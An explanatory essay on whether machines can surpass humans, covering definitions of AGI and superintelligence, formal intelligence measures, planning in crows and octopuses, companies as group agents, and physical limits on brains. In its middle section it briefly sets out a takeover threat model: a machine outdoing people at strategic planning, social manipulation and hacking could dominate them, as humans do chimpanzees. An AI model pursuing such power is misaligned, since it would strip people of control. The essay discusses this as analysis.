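# Intelligence beyond the human: whether machines can surpass people, improve themselves and act in society

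## What does it mean for something to be more intelligent than humans?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as playing chess, translating a letter or proving a theorem. People have discussed the possibility that these machines might one day surpass humans since the field began. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, talked about it on BBC radio in 1951. The possibility now influences the plans of companies and governments, and people who argue about it often use the same words in different senses.

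Judging whether something is more intelligent than humans requires comparing the two on more than one task. A pocket calculator is better than everyone at arithmetic, and a bat interprets sonar echoes better than any person, but hardly anybody would call either more intelligent than a human. We also have to decide which humans to compare with, and how far strength at one task makes up for weakness at another.

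### Language models and agents

Most of the current argument concerns large language models. A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text, and a neural network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, developers collect a huge amount of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then checks which token came next and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the network predicts text well. It also learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of the reasoning that people put into writing, because all of these help with prediction.

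The usual measure for this stage is perplexity, where lower is better. It equals exp(−m), where m is the average natural logarithm of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens that actually occurred. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, the same as in a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

After this pretraining, a network can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers add post-training. They show the model examples of good answers and adjust it towards answers that human or automatic raters prefer. They also give it mathematics and programming problems whose solutions a computer can check, and strengthen the steps that led to a correct result. Learning from such rewards is called reinforcement learning. Post-training accounts for a growing share of AI progress, according to the *International AI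 Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl), a review by more than 100 experts that heise online summarised in *AI Safety Report 2026*.

An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions. People and animals are agents. To make an agent out of a language model, engineers surround it with ordinary software called a harness, which holds the instructions, keeps a record of what has happened and connects the model to tools such as a web browser. The model receives the goal and the record and writes out an action, such as a command to run a program. The harness carries out the command, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, repeating this until the job is done. In most such systems the model's parameters stay fixed, and anything the agent finds out is stored in the record.

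### General intelligence, AGI and superintelligence

Psychologists have defined intelligence in dozens of ways. The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) compared many of these definitions in *Universal Intelligence* and drew on them to define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. General intelligence in this sense is a matter of degree, and a system with little of it is called narrow. The standard example of a narrow system is IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Legg and Hutter point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

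Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that is at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, as Google DeepMind defined it in 2025. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) collects several definitions that set a different bar. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which on its face includes plumbing as well as accountancy. Another definition uses a well-educated adult as the standard. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes the more basic objection that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, because people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools such as search engines.

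Superintelligence is a level above AGI. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) trace the idea to I. J. Good, a colleague of Turing. In 1965 Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and added that designing machines is one of those activities. The definition most common today comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". A system could meet this definition without greatly exceeding humans in every domain, and people can disagree about which domains are of interest.

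Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so well that together they far outperform any existing mind or institution. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and also thinks better, in the way that humans think better than chimpanzees. A thousand chimpanzees given a thousand years would still not arrive at calculus. Computers have the clearest advantage in speed and numbers, because a program runs faster on a faster machine and its owner can copy it perfectly, memories included.

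*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, has since proposed a much more demanding and more concrete standard. It takes AGI to be roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Under its definition, a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem, and do so perhaps ten times faster. The experts in this thought experiment have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could in principle build a superintelligence to do the work, and no machine could ever count as better than humans. A machine that beat the best individual in every field would meet Good's definition but might still fall well short of this one.

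### Measuring performance and measuring learning

All these definitions speak of performance across many tasks, and none explains how to add the tasks up. Legg and Hutter tried to settle that with a formula. They treat a task as an environment, which sends the agent observations and rewards and receives actions in return. In one of their examples the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses the number of heads, and a correct guess earns the money. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess. The universal intelligence of an agent is then

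Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning the rule by which it picks its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is a single environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent π can expect to collect in the environment μ.
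- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each additional bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

The set E is infinite, so its environments cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 is expected to answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

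Deep Blue scores badly on this measure. Chess is one environment among infinitely many, and a fairly complex one, so even perfect play adds little to the sum. A crude program that records which actions have brought reward after which observations would score higher, because it gains a little in almost every environment. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and plans accordingly. No program can compute K in general, so nobody can build AIXI or calculate any agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter did not know how humans would score, but suggested that they might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because human brains are largely specialised for human senses.

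It is doubtful that the formula solves the weighting problem. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence. A more serious problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-letter command for chess, for example, chess is very simple. Legg and Hutter anticipated this objection and replied that switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, and that this number is small for reasonable languages. But a hundred extra bits change a weight by a factor of 2^100. Hutter himself later proved with Leike, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), that a suitable choice of language can bring any computable agent arbitrarily close to the top score and AIXI arbitrarily close to the bottom. The defence therefore depends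 on which languages count as reasonable, and theorists have yet to agree on a natural one to use.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet raises a different objection, that performance reflects skill rather than intelligence, and that developers can produce skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top professionals, but within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its initial knowledge and its experience into new skills. By this definition, if two pupils start with the same knowledge and practise an unfamiliar game for the same number of hours, the one who ends up playing better is more intelligent.

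The definition has a mathematical form too. Part of it is the difficulty of generalising from practice to the real test:

difficulty = H(solution, given the practice solution) / H(solution)

H is again the length of the shortest program, "solution" is the shortest program that passes the test, and "practice solution" is the shortest one that scored perfectly during practice. If the practice solution already passes the test, the difficulty is 0 and success proves little. If it is no help at all, the difficulty is 1. Chollet built a set of visual puzzles, ARC, along these lines, aiming to make them easy for people and to make memorised answers useless. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle.

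Both approaches reward fast learning. An agent in Legg and Hutter's scheme enters each environment without being told the rules and collects rewards while it learns, so faster learners score higher. But Legg and Hutter disregard how an agent acquired its abilities, whereas Chollet discounts prior knowledge and practice. A language model trained on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes may therefore be more capable than people at a task but less intelligent by Chollet's standard. Capability is what matters to an employer or an opponent, but efficiency matters more when a problem arises for which nobody has training data.

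Chollet also thinks an absolute scale is a mistake. His formula includes a value for each task, which he calls subjective and sets according to what matters to people.

### Is there a single scale?

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, went further in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his site The Technium in 2017, and called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He argued that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because each combines many kinds of thinking in different proportions. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do. Kelly expects AI to develop into new kinds of mind that differ from the human mind without ranking above it.

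Seen this way, human intelligence looks less general. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, point out that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess for a human, but that a program that plays far better is no longer particularly hard to write. Chollet notes that people are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, a task close to everyday navigation, but do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb at finding the longest. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has answered that the brain is still general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of any of these, and that under real limits they can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. They propose aiming for AI that can learn to exceed humans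 at anything important that humans do, and can also fill the gaps where humans are incapable. This definition drops the word "general", but someone still has to decide what is important.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the point about importance. They argue that if someone lists all the types of task, weights each one and calculates a total for each system, someone else can always choose different weights that are about as plausible but give very different results. A small example with invented scores from 0 to 100 illustrates this.

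| Task | System A | System B | Weights X | Weights Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving equations | 90 | 50 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Negotiating a contract | 60 | 70 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Folding laundry | 20 | 80 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

With weights X, system A gets 54 + 18 + 2 = 74 and system B gets 30 + 21 + 8 = 59. With weights Y, A gets 18 + 18 + 10 = 46 and B gets 10 + 21 + 40 = 71. The ranking reverses even though the abilities are the same. A mathematician might choose X and a hotel manager Y, and they couldn't tell from the scores who is right.

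The choice would matter less if abilities rose and fell together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, ran the same analysis on language models, using benchmarks in place of mental tests. One factor accounted for 90% of the variation across 19 models and five benchmarks. On a set of four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when models built for step-by-step reasoning arrived. The later group contains only four models, so the fall is at most weak evidence of a real change. The 90% figure is also hard to interpret, because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, and this alone makes scores move together.

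Krakauer's result gives some support for ranking language models against one another on a single scale, but much less for placing a person on that scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but that no one should infer that the models have the other abilities that tend to accompany such a score in people.

The question matters in practice. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development with perplexity as the shared metric (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Perplexity ranks models on a given body of test text, but choosing between program code, novels and laboratory reports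 for that text is a weighting like any other, and a perplexity figure has to be tied to actual abilities before it can be used to compare models with people.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel would give up the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. They expect AI to remain what they call strange intelligence, a mix of superhuman abilities and failures that few humans would show. An image classifier may recognise thousands of objects and then take a strawberry for a toy poodle. People fall for optical illusions that would seem just as ridiculous to a being immune to them, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. On this view, a system's general intelligence can't be judged from one brilliant result or one absurd mistake, even if the mistake looks to a human observer like proof that the system understands nothing.

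A machine could still do better on every task. Suppose the example also includes a system C that scores 95, 75 and 85. It beats B by 45, 5 and 5 points, so its total is at least 5 points higher under any nonnegative weights that add up to 1. It also beats A under any such weights. The ranking does not depend on how the scores were scaled, because C does better on each task. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument in reply to Kelly in 2019, saying that a machine could exceed people on every relevant dimension of intelligence and would then be smarter even by Kelly's strict standard. The argument holds only for the tasks on the list, and C may no longer lead on all of them if remembering acorns is added.

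Kelly doubts that any such machine will exist, arguing that engineers cannot optimise everything at once and that a mind that does everything will therefore do each thing less well than a specialist. That may well be true, but the machine only has to outperform people, not the best specialised machines. If a modest program can beat Carlsen, a system can be mediocre at chess by machine standards and still beat every human. The system need not be a single mind, since Genewein and colleagues count a collective of millions of running copies as one superintelligence.

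Russell's second reply, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, assumes less. He observes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people allow it. Only some abilities bring control over the world, and Bostrom's book names strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity among them. A machine that outdid people at these could be more powerful than them even if it could not do laundry. This list is less arbitrary than the weights in the example, because which abilities bring power is a question of fact, although the answer depends on the society in which the machine operates.

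Anyone who accepts these replies has to drop the claim that "smarter than humans" is always meaningless. The phrase has a clear meaning when one system is better at everything on an agreed list, and it can matter a great deal even when no system is. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept this, since they already grant that intelligence may be broader or narrower and reject only the reduction to a single quantity. The defenders of superintelligence have conceded that their term has no meaning without a list of tasks and a group of people to compare with. If a machine is better than people at some of the tasks and worse at others, there may be no fact about which is more intelligent overall. A graph of intelligence rising over time also has to specify the tests and weights used to calculate it.

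## Are humans the only intelligence at work in society today?

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence does not require a human brain, so humans may not be the only intelligence at work in society. Other animals and the organisations that people form, such as companies and states, are candidates that existed long before computers.

### Crows that plan ahead

Some impressive animal behaviour is weak evidence of intelligence. Pigeons can find their way home from more than 100 kilometres away, but Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, point out that nobody would call an individual pigeon intelligent for this, because evolution has given the skill to the whole species. An animal's ability to solve problems that its species does not meet in the wild is better evidence.

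Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, tested whether crows can prepare for a particular future event. They used three devices that held food. A stick would get the food out of a tube, a stone would collapse a platform, and a hook would set off a dispenser. In each trial a crow looked at one device for a minute, then moved to a compartment out of sight of the device. Five minutes later the researchers offered it a choice of a stick, a stone, a hook, a ball and a small piece of apple, which crows like less than meat. Ten minutes after choosing, the crow could return to the device with its tool.

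The crows had practised this routine only with the tube, so the stick was the object they had most reason to associate with food. The test used the platform and the dispenser, so a crow that picked the object that had most often brought food would take the stick and fail. A crow that picked at random would be right 20% of the time. Nine crows began training, and the four that reached the test chose correctly in nine, seven, seven and three of their ten trials. A crow choosing at random would get seven or more right out of ten less than once in a thousand tests. The birds never took the ball or the apple, so perhaps they were choosing among only three objects, but even then a crow would get seven or more right by luck only about once in fifty tests.

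Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the crows may have acted out of habit. They already knew which tool went with which device, so a bird could pass the test by remembering the device and taking the matching tool, without thinking about the future. Boeckle and colleagues consider this unlikely but cannot rule it out. They suggest a control in which the researchers destroy the device in front of the crow. A crow that plans should then take the apple.

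An earlier experiment required longer plans. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) gave crows a stick and used screens to keep three things out of sight of one another: a tube containing a stone, a tube containing another stick, and a platform that released meat when a stone landed on it. The crow had to fetch the stone with its stick, ignore the other stick, and carry the stone to the platform. The researchers later mixed these problems with trials in which the crow started with a stone and could go straight to the meat, so the crow also had to keep the final goal in mind. Four of eight crows mastered the mixed trials, three within 60 trials and one in 69. They needed a lot of practice first, making about 31 errors on average in the harder stage of training.

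Judging by their names, ages and sexes, eight of the nine crows in the 2020 study had also taken part in this one. The two papers provide good evidence that some crows can plan, but little evidence of how common the ability is.

### An octopus and an L-shaped box

The octopus is a much more distant relative. Its last common ancestor with humans lived about 600 million years ago and was probably something like a small flat worm, according to *Fighting human hubris* (Hoffmann, 2023). Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and it has no brain regions that correspond one-to-one with ours.

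Richter, Hochner and Kuba (2016), in *Pull or Push?*, gave seven wild-caught octopuses an L-shaped box with a piece of shrimp inside. The box stuck halfway through a tight hole in a clear plastic wall. Octopuses instinctively pull on anything they grab, but pulling alone would not free this box, and the animal had to lever it around its corner. Once all seven could do this, the researchers replaced the clear wall with an opaque one, then turned the box upside down, and finally presented it in four orientations in random order.

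The octopuses tended to slow down after a change and then recover. Five of the seven reached 80% success on the first day with the box upside down, and six did on the first day of random orientations. They did about equally well with all four orientations, which suggests that they had learned how to handle the box rather than memorized a fixed series of movements. They learned slowly, however, and one needed 24 days to master the first version of the puzzle.

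Hoffmann describes octopuses as rather slow learners in the laboratory, with mixed results. Yet some captive octopuses seem to have worked out within minutes that squirting water at a bright light puts it out. Low scores may partly reflect a lack of interest. In *Octopus vulgaris Exhibits Interindividual Differences in Behavioural and Problem-Solving Performance*, Dissegna, Borrelli and colleagues (2023) found that octopuses keener to approach new objects were more likely to open a puzzle box, although they did not solve it any faster.

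### Did intelligence evolve more than once?

The ancestor we share with octopuses was far too simple to have passed on problem-solving of this kind, so the octopus must have evolved it separately. It is less obvious whether birds did too. Mammals do much of their complex processing in the neocortex, a sheet of neurons in six layers. Birds have clusters of neurons with no such layers, and for the first half of the twentieth century anatomists took this to mean that birds acted mostly by reflex.

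Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) recounts how researchers discredited that view. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found that one of these clusters, the dorsal ventricular ridge, has wiring much like that of the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited the circuits from a common ancestor, a lizard-like animal that lived 320 million years ago. A few decades later Luis Puelles compared embryos, found that the two structures grow from different parts of the developing brain, and concluded that they had evolved independently.

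In February 2025 the journal *Science* published three studies that bear on the dispute. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared chicks, mice and geckos. All three animals have a circuit in which some neurons receive signals from the senses, others combine them, and others send the result to the rest of the brain. To identify the neurons that formed at a given time, the researchers injected a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA. The receiving neurons form first in the chick's ridge, but in the mouse other neurons form before them. The chick's circuit also grows from a part of the embryo that in mammals produces mainly the amygdala and areas for smell.

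The cells differ as well. Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron, which dampen other neurons' activity, with mammals and reptiles, but that most of their excitatory neurons have diverged (*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, 2025). Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues compared the stretches of DNA that control which genes are active, and found that certain bird neurons still resemble those in the deep layers of the neocortex (*Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, 2025).

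Rueda-Alaña and colleagues favour independent evolution but cannot rule out a common origin. They assume that a circuit inherited from a common ancestor would still develop as it did in that ancestor, but evolution might have kept the circuit and changed how the embryo builds it. They think this unlikely because they know of no circuit with an accepted common origin whose development differs so much between species. Other specialists are still divided. Quanta Magazine reports that Maria Tosches of Columbia University thinks Puelles was right, while Onur Güntürkün of Ruhr University Bochum thinks the results fit Karten's ideas better.

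A crow has no neocortex, yet Güntürkün says a bird with a 10-gram brain does "pretty much the same" as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. Complex problem-solving therefore doesn't require a mammal's brain anatomy, even if birds and mammals inherited some of the wiring from the same ancestor.

### What animals lack

Pothos and Widdows looked for an ingredient of human intelligence that all other animals lack and found one clear case, complex language, especially when written. Some animals make tools, and some change their methods when circumstances change, but there is no evidence that any do science. Pothos and Widdows conclude that human intelligence does not otherwise differ in kind from that of many animals.

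That exception matters greatly because language lets people build on what others have found out. Each generation adds to the knowledge it inherits, until the total is far beyond what anyone could work out alone. Researchers call this cumulative culture. Biologists have reported simple forms of it in other species, but nothing like a library or a legal code. The octopus is the extreme case. It lives mostly alone, usually for less than five years, and the mother dies once her eggs hatch, so she cannot teach her young anything she has learned, such as how to open the L-shaped box.

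Animals work in human society. Dogs guide blind people and search luggage for explosives, often better than any person could. But people decide the job and train the dog to do it, and the dog cannot read the law it helps to enforce or propose a better one.

### Companies as agents

Companies and states, by contrast, run large parts of society. People have long compared them to artificial beings, and Thomas Hobbes called the state an "artificial man" in the seventeenth century. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the idea into a theory. In their sense, an agent has aims and beliefs about the world, and uses its beliefs to pursue its aims. People waiting at a bus stop do not form an agent together, but a company may if it has procedures for deciding what it holds to be true and what it will do about it.

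A group's beliefs cannot always be the beliefs of most of its members. For example, suppose that a company will sell a new drug if and only if the drug works and is safe, and that its three directors disagree.

| | Does it work? | Is it safe? | Should we sell it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each director's views are consistent, the majority's views are not. The directors vote two to one that the drug works, that it is safe, and that the company should not sell it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If the company votes on whether the drug works and whether it is safe, then applies its rule to decide on the sale, it will sell the drug against the wishes of two of its three directors. If it votes only on the sale, it will reject the drug, although most directors think it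 works and most think it is safe. To be consistent, the company must go against the majority on at least one of the three questions.

If there is also a third condition, that patients can afford the drug, and each director doubts a different condition, then each condition passes by two votes to one. The company therefore sells the drug, even though every director would have decided against it.

Changing the voting rule does not remove the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements on connected questions like these if it accepts any consistent set of views from each member, treats all members equally, and settles every question by the same rule, using only the members' answers to that question. A group that wants to be consistent has to give up one of these requirements. If it votes on the conditions and derives the conclusion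 from them, for example, it no longer settles every question by the same rule.

This involves nothing supernatural, since anyone who knows the directors' votes and the company's procedure can work out the result. But someone who polled the directors on whether to sell the drug would wrongly predict what the company will do, and List and Pettit take this as a reason to treat the company as an agent in its own right. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) asks whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an account based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work, which starts from individuals who synchronise their intentions. A sceptic could hold that "the company decided" is shorthand for what certain people decided together. That works for many decisions, but in the case with three conditions it is hard to say whose decision the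 phrase would stand for, because nobody was in favour of selling.

The case also matters for blame, because if the drug harms patients, each director can truthfully say they opposed selling it. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that sufficiently organised groups can bear responsibility that does not reduce to that of their members, which supports holding companies liable in civil and even criminal law. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that companies and AI systems can both be non-human agents that pursue goals and affect society, so they raise some of the same questions about responsibility and rights.

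The discursive dilemma is evidence of agency but not of great intelligence, because a computer program of a few lines could apply the drug company's rule. A real company is capable because of its staff's knowledge and skill and the way it combines their work.

### Markets and bureaucracies

Other writers include systems that have no board of directors and no plan. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, calls markets, bureaucracies and democracies "slow-AI", though he does not mean neural networks. Crooked Timber's *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023) describes markets and state bureaucracies as social technologies that are alien to small communities but much better at handling complexity.

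Former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig gives the fullest version of the argument in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022). He describes intelligence as an opaque ability to take in information, process it, and produce decisions or information of higher value. Markets do this with prices. In an example the economist Friedrich Hayek gave in 1945, a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin. Hardly any of them know, or need to know, what happened to the supply. A bureaucracy does something similar with forms, sorting millions of people's lives into categories that an official can process by rule.

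Danzig argues that these systems are powerful because they leave information out. A price or a ticked box omits nearly everything about the person behind it, which makes it easy to compare with a million others but also infuriates people whose own case does not fit. The systems find patterns without understanding causes, much as someone could use a barometer to predict rain without knowing why the two go together. Danzig makes an exception for the senior officials who supervise a bureaucracy, since they can think about causes.

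He put the deep learning of January 2022 in the same class, and wrote that machines, markets and lower-level bureaucracies "do not challenge the human monopoly on conceptual thinking". AI has changed a great deal since then, but *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* still adds today's large models to this class, because they too reorganise information that people have produced.

Danzig's definition is too generous in counting opacity as part of intelligence, because a market would then become less intelligent whenever an economist explained how it works, even though its prices stayed the same. Legg and Hutter instead define intelligence by the ability to achieve goals. Under their definition, a market processes information but is not an intelligent agent, because only its buyers and sellers have goals. A company with a strategy and the means to carry it out has a much better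 claim to being one.

### How much of the comparison survives

The obvious objection is that organisations consist of people. A crow gets its meat without human help, but a company would soon stop functioning if all its employees stopped thinking about its business. Even the price of tin moves because people decide to buy and sell, or write software that trades for them.

Organisations can achieve far more than any of their members could alone, such as designing and building an airliner. A sufficiently capable organisation would count as a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. But a company designs an airliner by dividing the work into parts that individual engineers can understand. If one part needed an idea that no human could understand, hiring more engineers would not help.

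Because organisations depend on people, people can also stop them. Danzig quotes the sociologist Max Weber on the Prussian state, where the individual obeyed orders "setting aside judgments either of its rationality or morality". Officials often behave like this, sometimes with terrible results. But they can also refuse, resign or talk to a newspaper, and a policy fails if nobody will implement it.

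Danzig himself stresses another difference, which is speed. Societies had centuries to learn how to control markets and bureaucracies as those systems developed, and he expects them to have much less time to learn how to control machine intelligence. Some markets already move faster than people can follow. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. But computerised trading made that speed possible, so the episode is better evidence about software than about organisations that run on human judgement.

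Part of the analogy still holds and is important. People already live with powerful agents that are not individual humans and whose decisions may match nobody's opinion, and legislators have written laws to hold these agents to account. This does not show that an agent with no people in it could run a company or a ministry, or that existing laws could control one. Fines and prison sentences work largely because shareholders and directors want to avoid them.

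Until language models arrived, humans had a monopoly on complex language and the reasoning that depends on it. Crows can plan without language, and a company can reach a decision that none of its directors supports, but only people could read a contract, argue about a law or explain a scientific theory. Every organisation that needed such work had to get it from people.

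## Could machines be barred in principle from surpassing humans?

Throughout history, only humans have been capable of complex language and reasoning, but this could change. It would be permanent only if something prevented every possible machine from matching people. Philosophers and mathematicians were arguing about whether such a barrier exists long before there were machines advanced enough to be worth testing.

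### The argument from evolution

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), gave a careful argument that there is no barrier. He counts only behaviour, meaning what a system puts out in response to what it takes in. This sets aside whether a machine really understands anything, the question behind John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, because a machine with superhuman outputs would change the world either way. Stripped of its predictions about timing, the argument has three premises:

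1. Evolution produced human intelligence by a physical process.
2. If a physical process produced human intelligence, people can produce it artificially.
3. At least one artificial method that reaches the human level can go beyond it.

It follows that people can build machines more intelligent than any human. Chalmers thought they would do so within centuries, unless a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest prevented it.

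Few scientists would deny that evolution was a physical process, but it may have needed enormous luck to produce human intelligence. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved problem-solving separately, so that ability was probably not a fluke. Complex language may have been, since only one living species has it. But luck affects how long a blind search would take, not whether its result is possible. If evolution produced human intelligence once, then some arrangement of matter can produce it.

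Engineers have an advantage over evolution because they can aim at a goal and abandon a bad design before building it. Chalmers also argues more directly that they could succeed. The brain seems to be made of parts that obey physical laws, and if a computer can simulate those parts as closely as anyone likes, a detailed enough simulation of a person's brain will behave like that person. This argument assumes more than the argument from evolution does, and critics have focused on it.

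The premise that machines can go beyond the human level also needs an argument. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but people cannot refine the process to produce more intelligent children. A perfect simulation of a brain would be only as intelligent as the original, though it might run faster. Machine learning is different, because developers can enlarge the network, improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Someone who rejects the premise has to hold either that humans are close to the highest possible intelligence, or that people's ability to build more intelligent machines runs out just as machines reach the human level. Chalmers finds both ideas implausible but does not claim to refute them. Chess offers some evidence against such a ceiling, since programs kept improving after they overtook the human champions.

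None of this depends on optimism about the technology of 2010, when Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

### How much room is there above the human brain?

Physics allows machines to send signals much faster than human brains can. The fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at around 100 metres per second, while signals in electronic computers travel at around 100 million metres per second, according to *On the spatiotemporal behavior in biology-mimicking computing systems* (2020). At top speed, a nerve signal crosses 10 centimetres of brain in about a millisecond. An electronic signal covers about 100 kilometres in that time, so a machine the size of a large city could pass messages from end to end as quickly as a brain does.

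Neurons also fire slowly. A neuron in the cortex typically sends a few electrical pulses per second, while a computer chip goes through billions of steps. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because billions of neurons work at once and a pulse is not equivalent to a step in a program. But it shows that nothing in physics limits thinking to the speed of neurons.

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of what the body uses at rest. A larger brain would need more food, and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Neither limit applies to a data centre, and one that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains. The comparison also shows how efficient brains are, and Genewein and colleagues, in their Google DeepMind report on the path from AGI to superintelligence, accept that analogue hardware could in principle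 use less energy than digital computers. High power consumption raises the cost of a machine without making it impossible.

Human behaviour is surprisingly slow given how many neurons produce it. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) put its rate at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A good typist produces two words per second, or about ten characters. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, which makes the typist's rate about 10 bits per second. A Rubik's cube champion looked at a scrambled cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. Identifying one of the cube's 43 quintillion arrangements takes about 65 bits, so the champion took in about 11.8 bits per second while looking at it.

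| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

"About 10" is therefore a rough order of magnitude. Even the highest figure is far below the rate at which the senses take in information. A single cone cell can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in one eye add up to about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister have no full explanation for the gap. The slowness of individual neurons does not explain it, because a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person.

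*More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) stresses that the figure covers only differences that change the outcome of a task. Pressing a key harder does not count, because it does not change the text. For the same reason, a brain implant might not help much. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that someone typing through a very advanced implant might communicate about as fast as someone talking on the phone.

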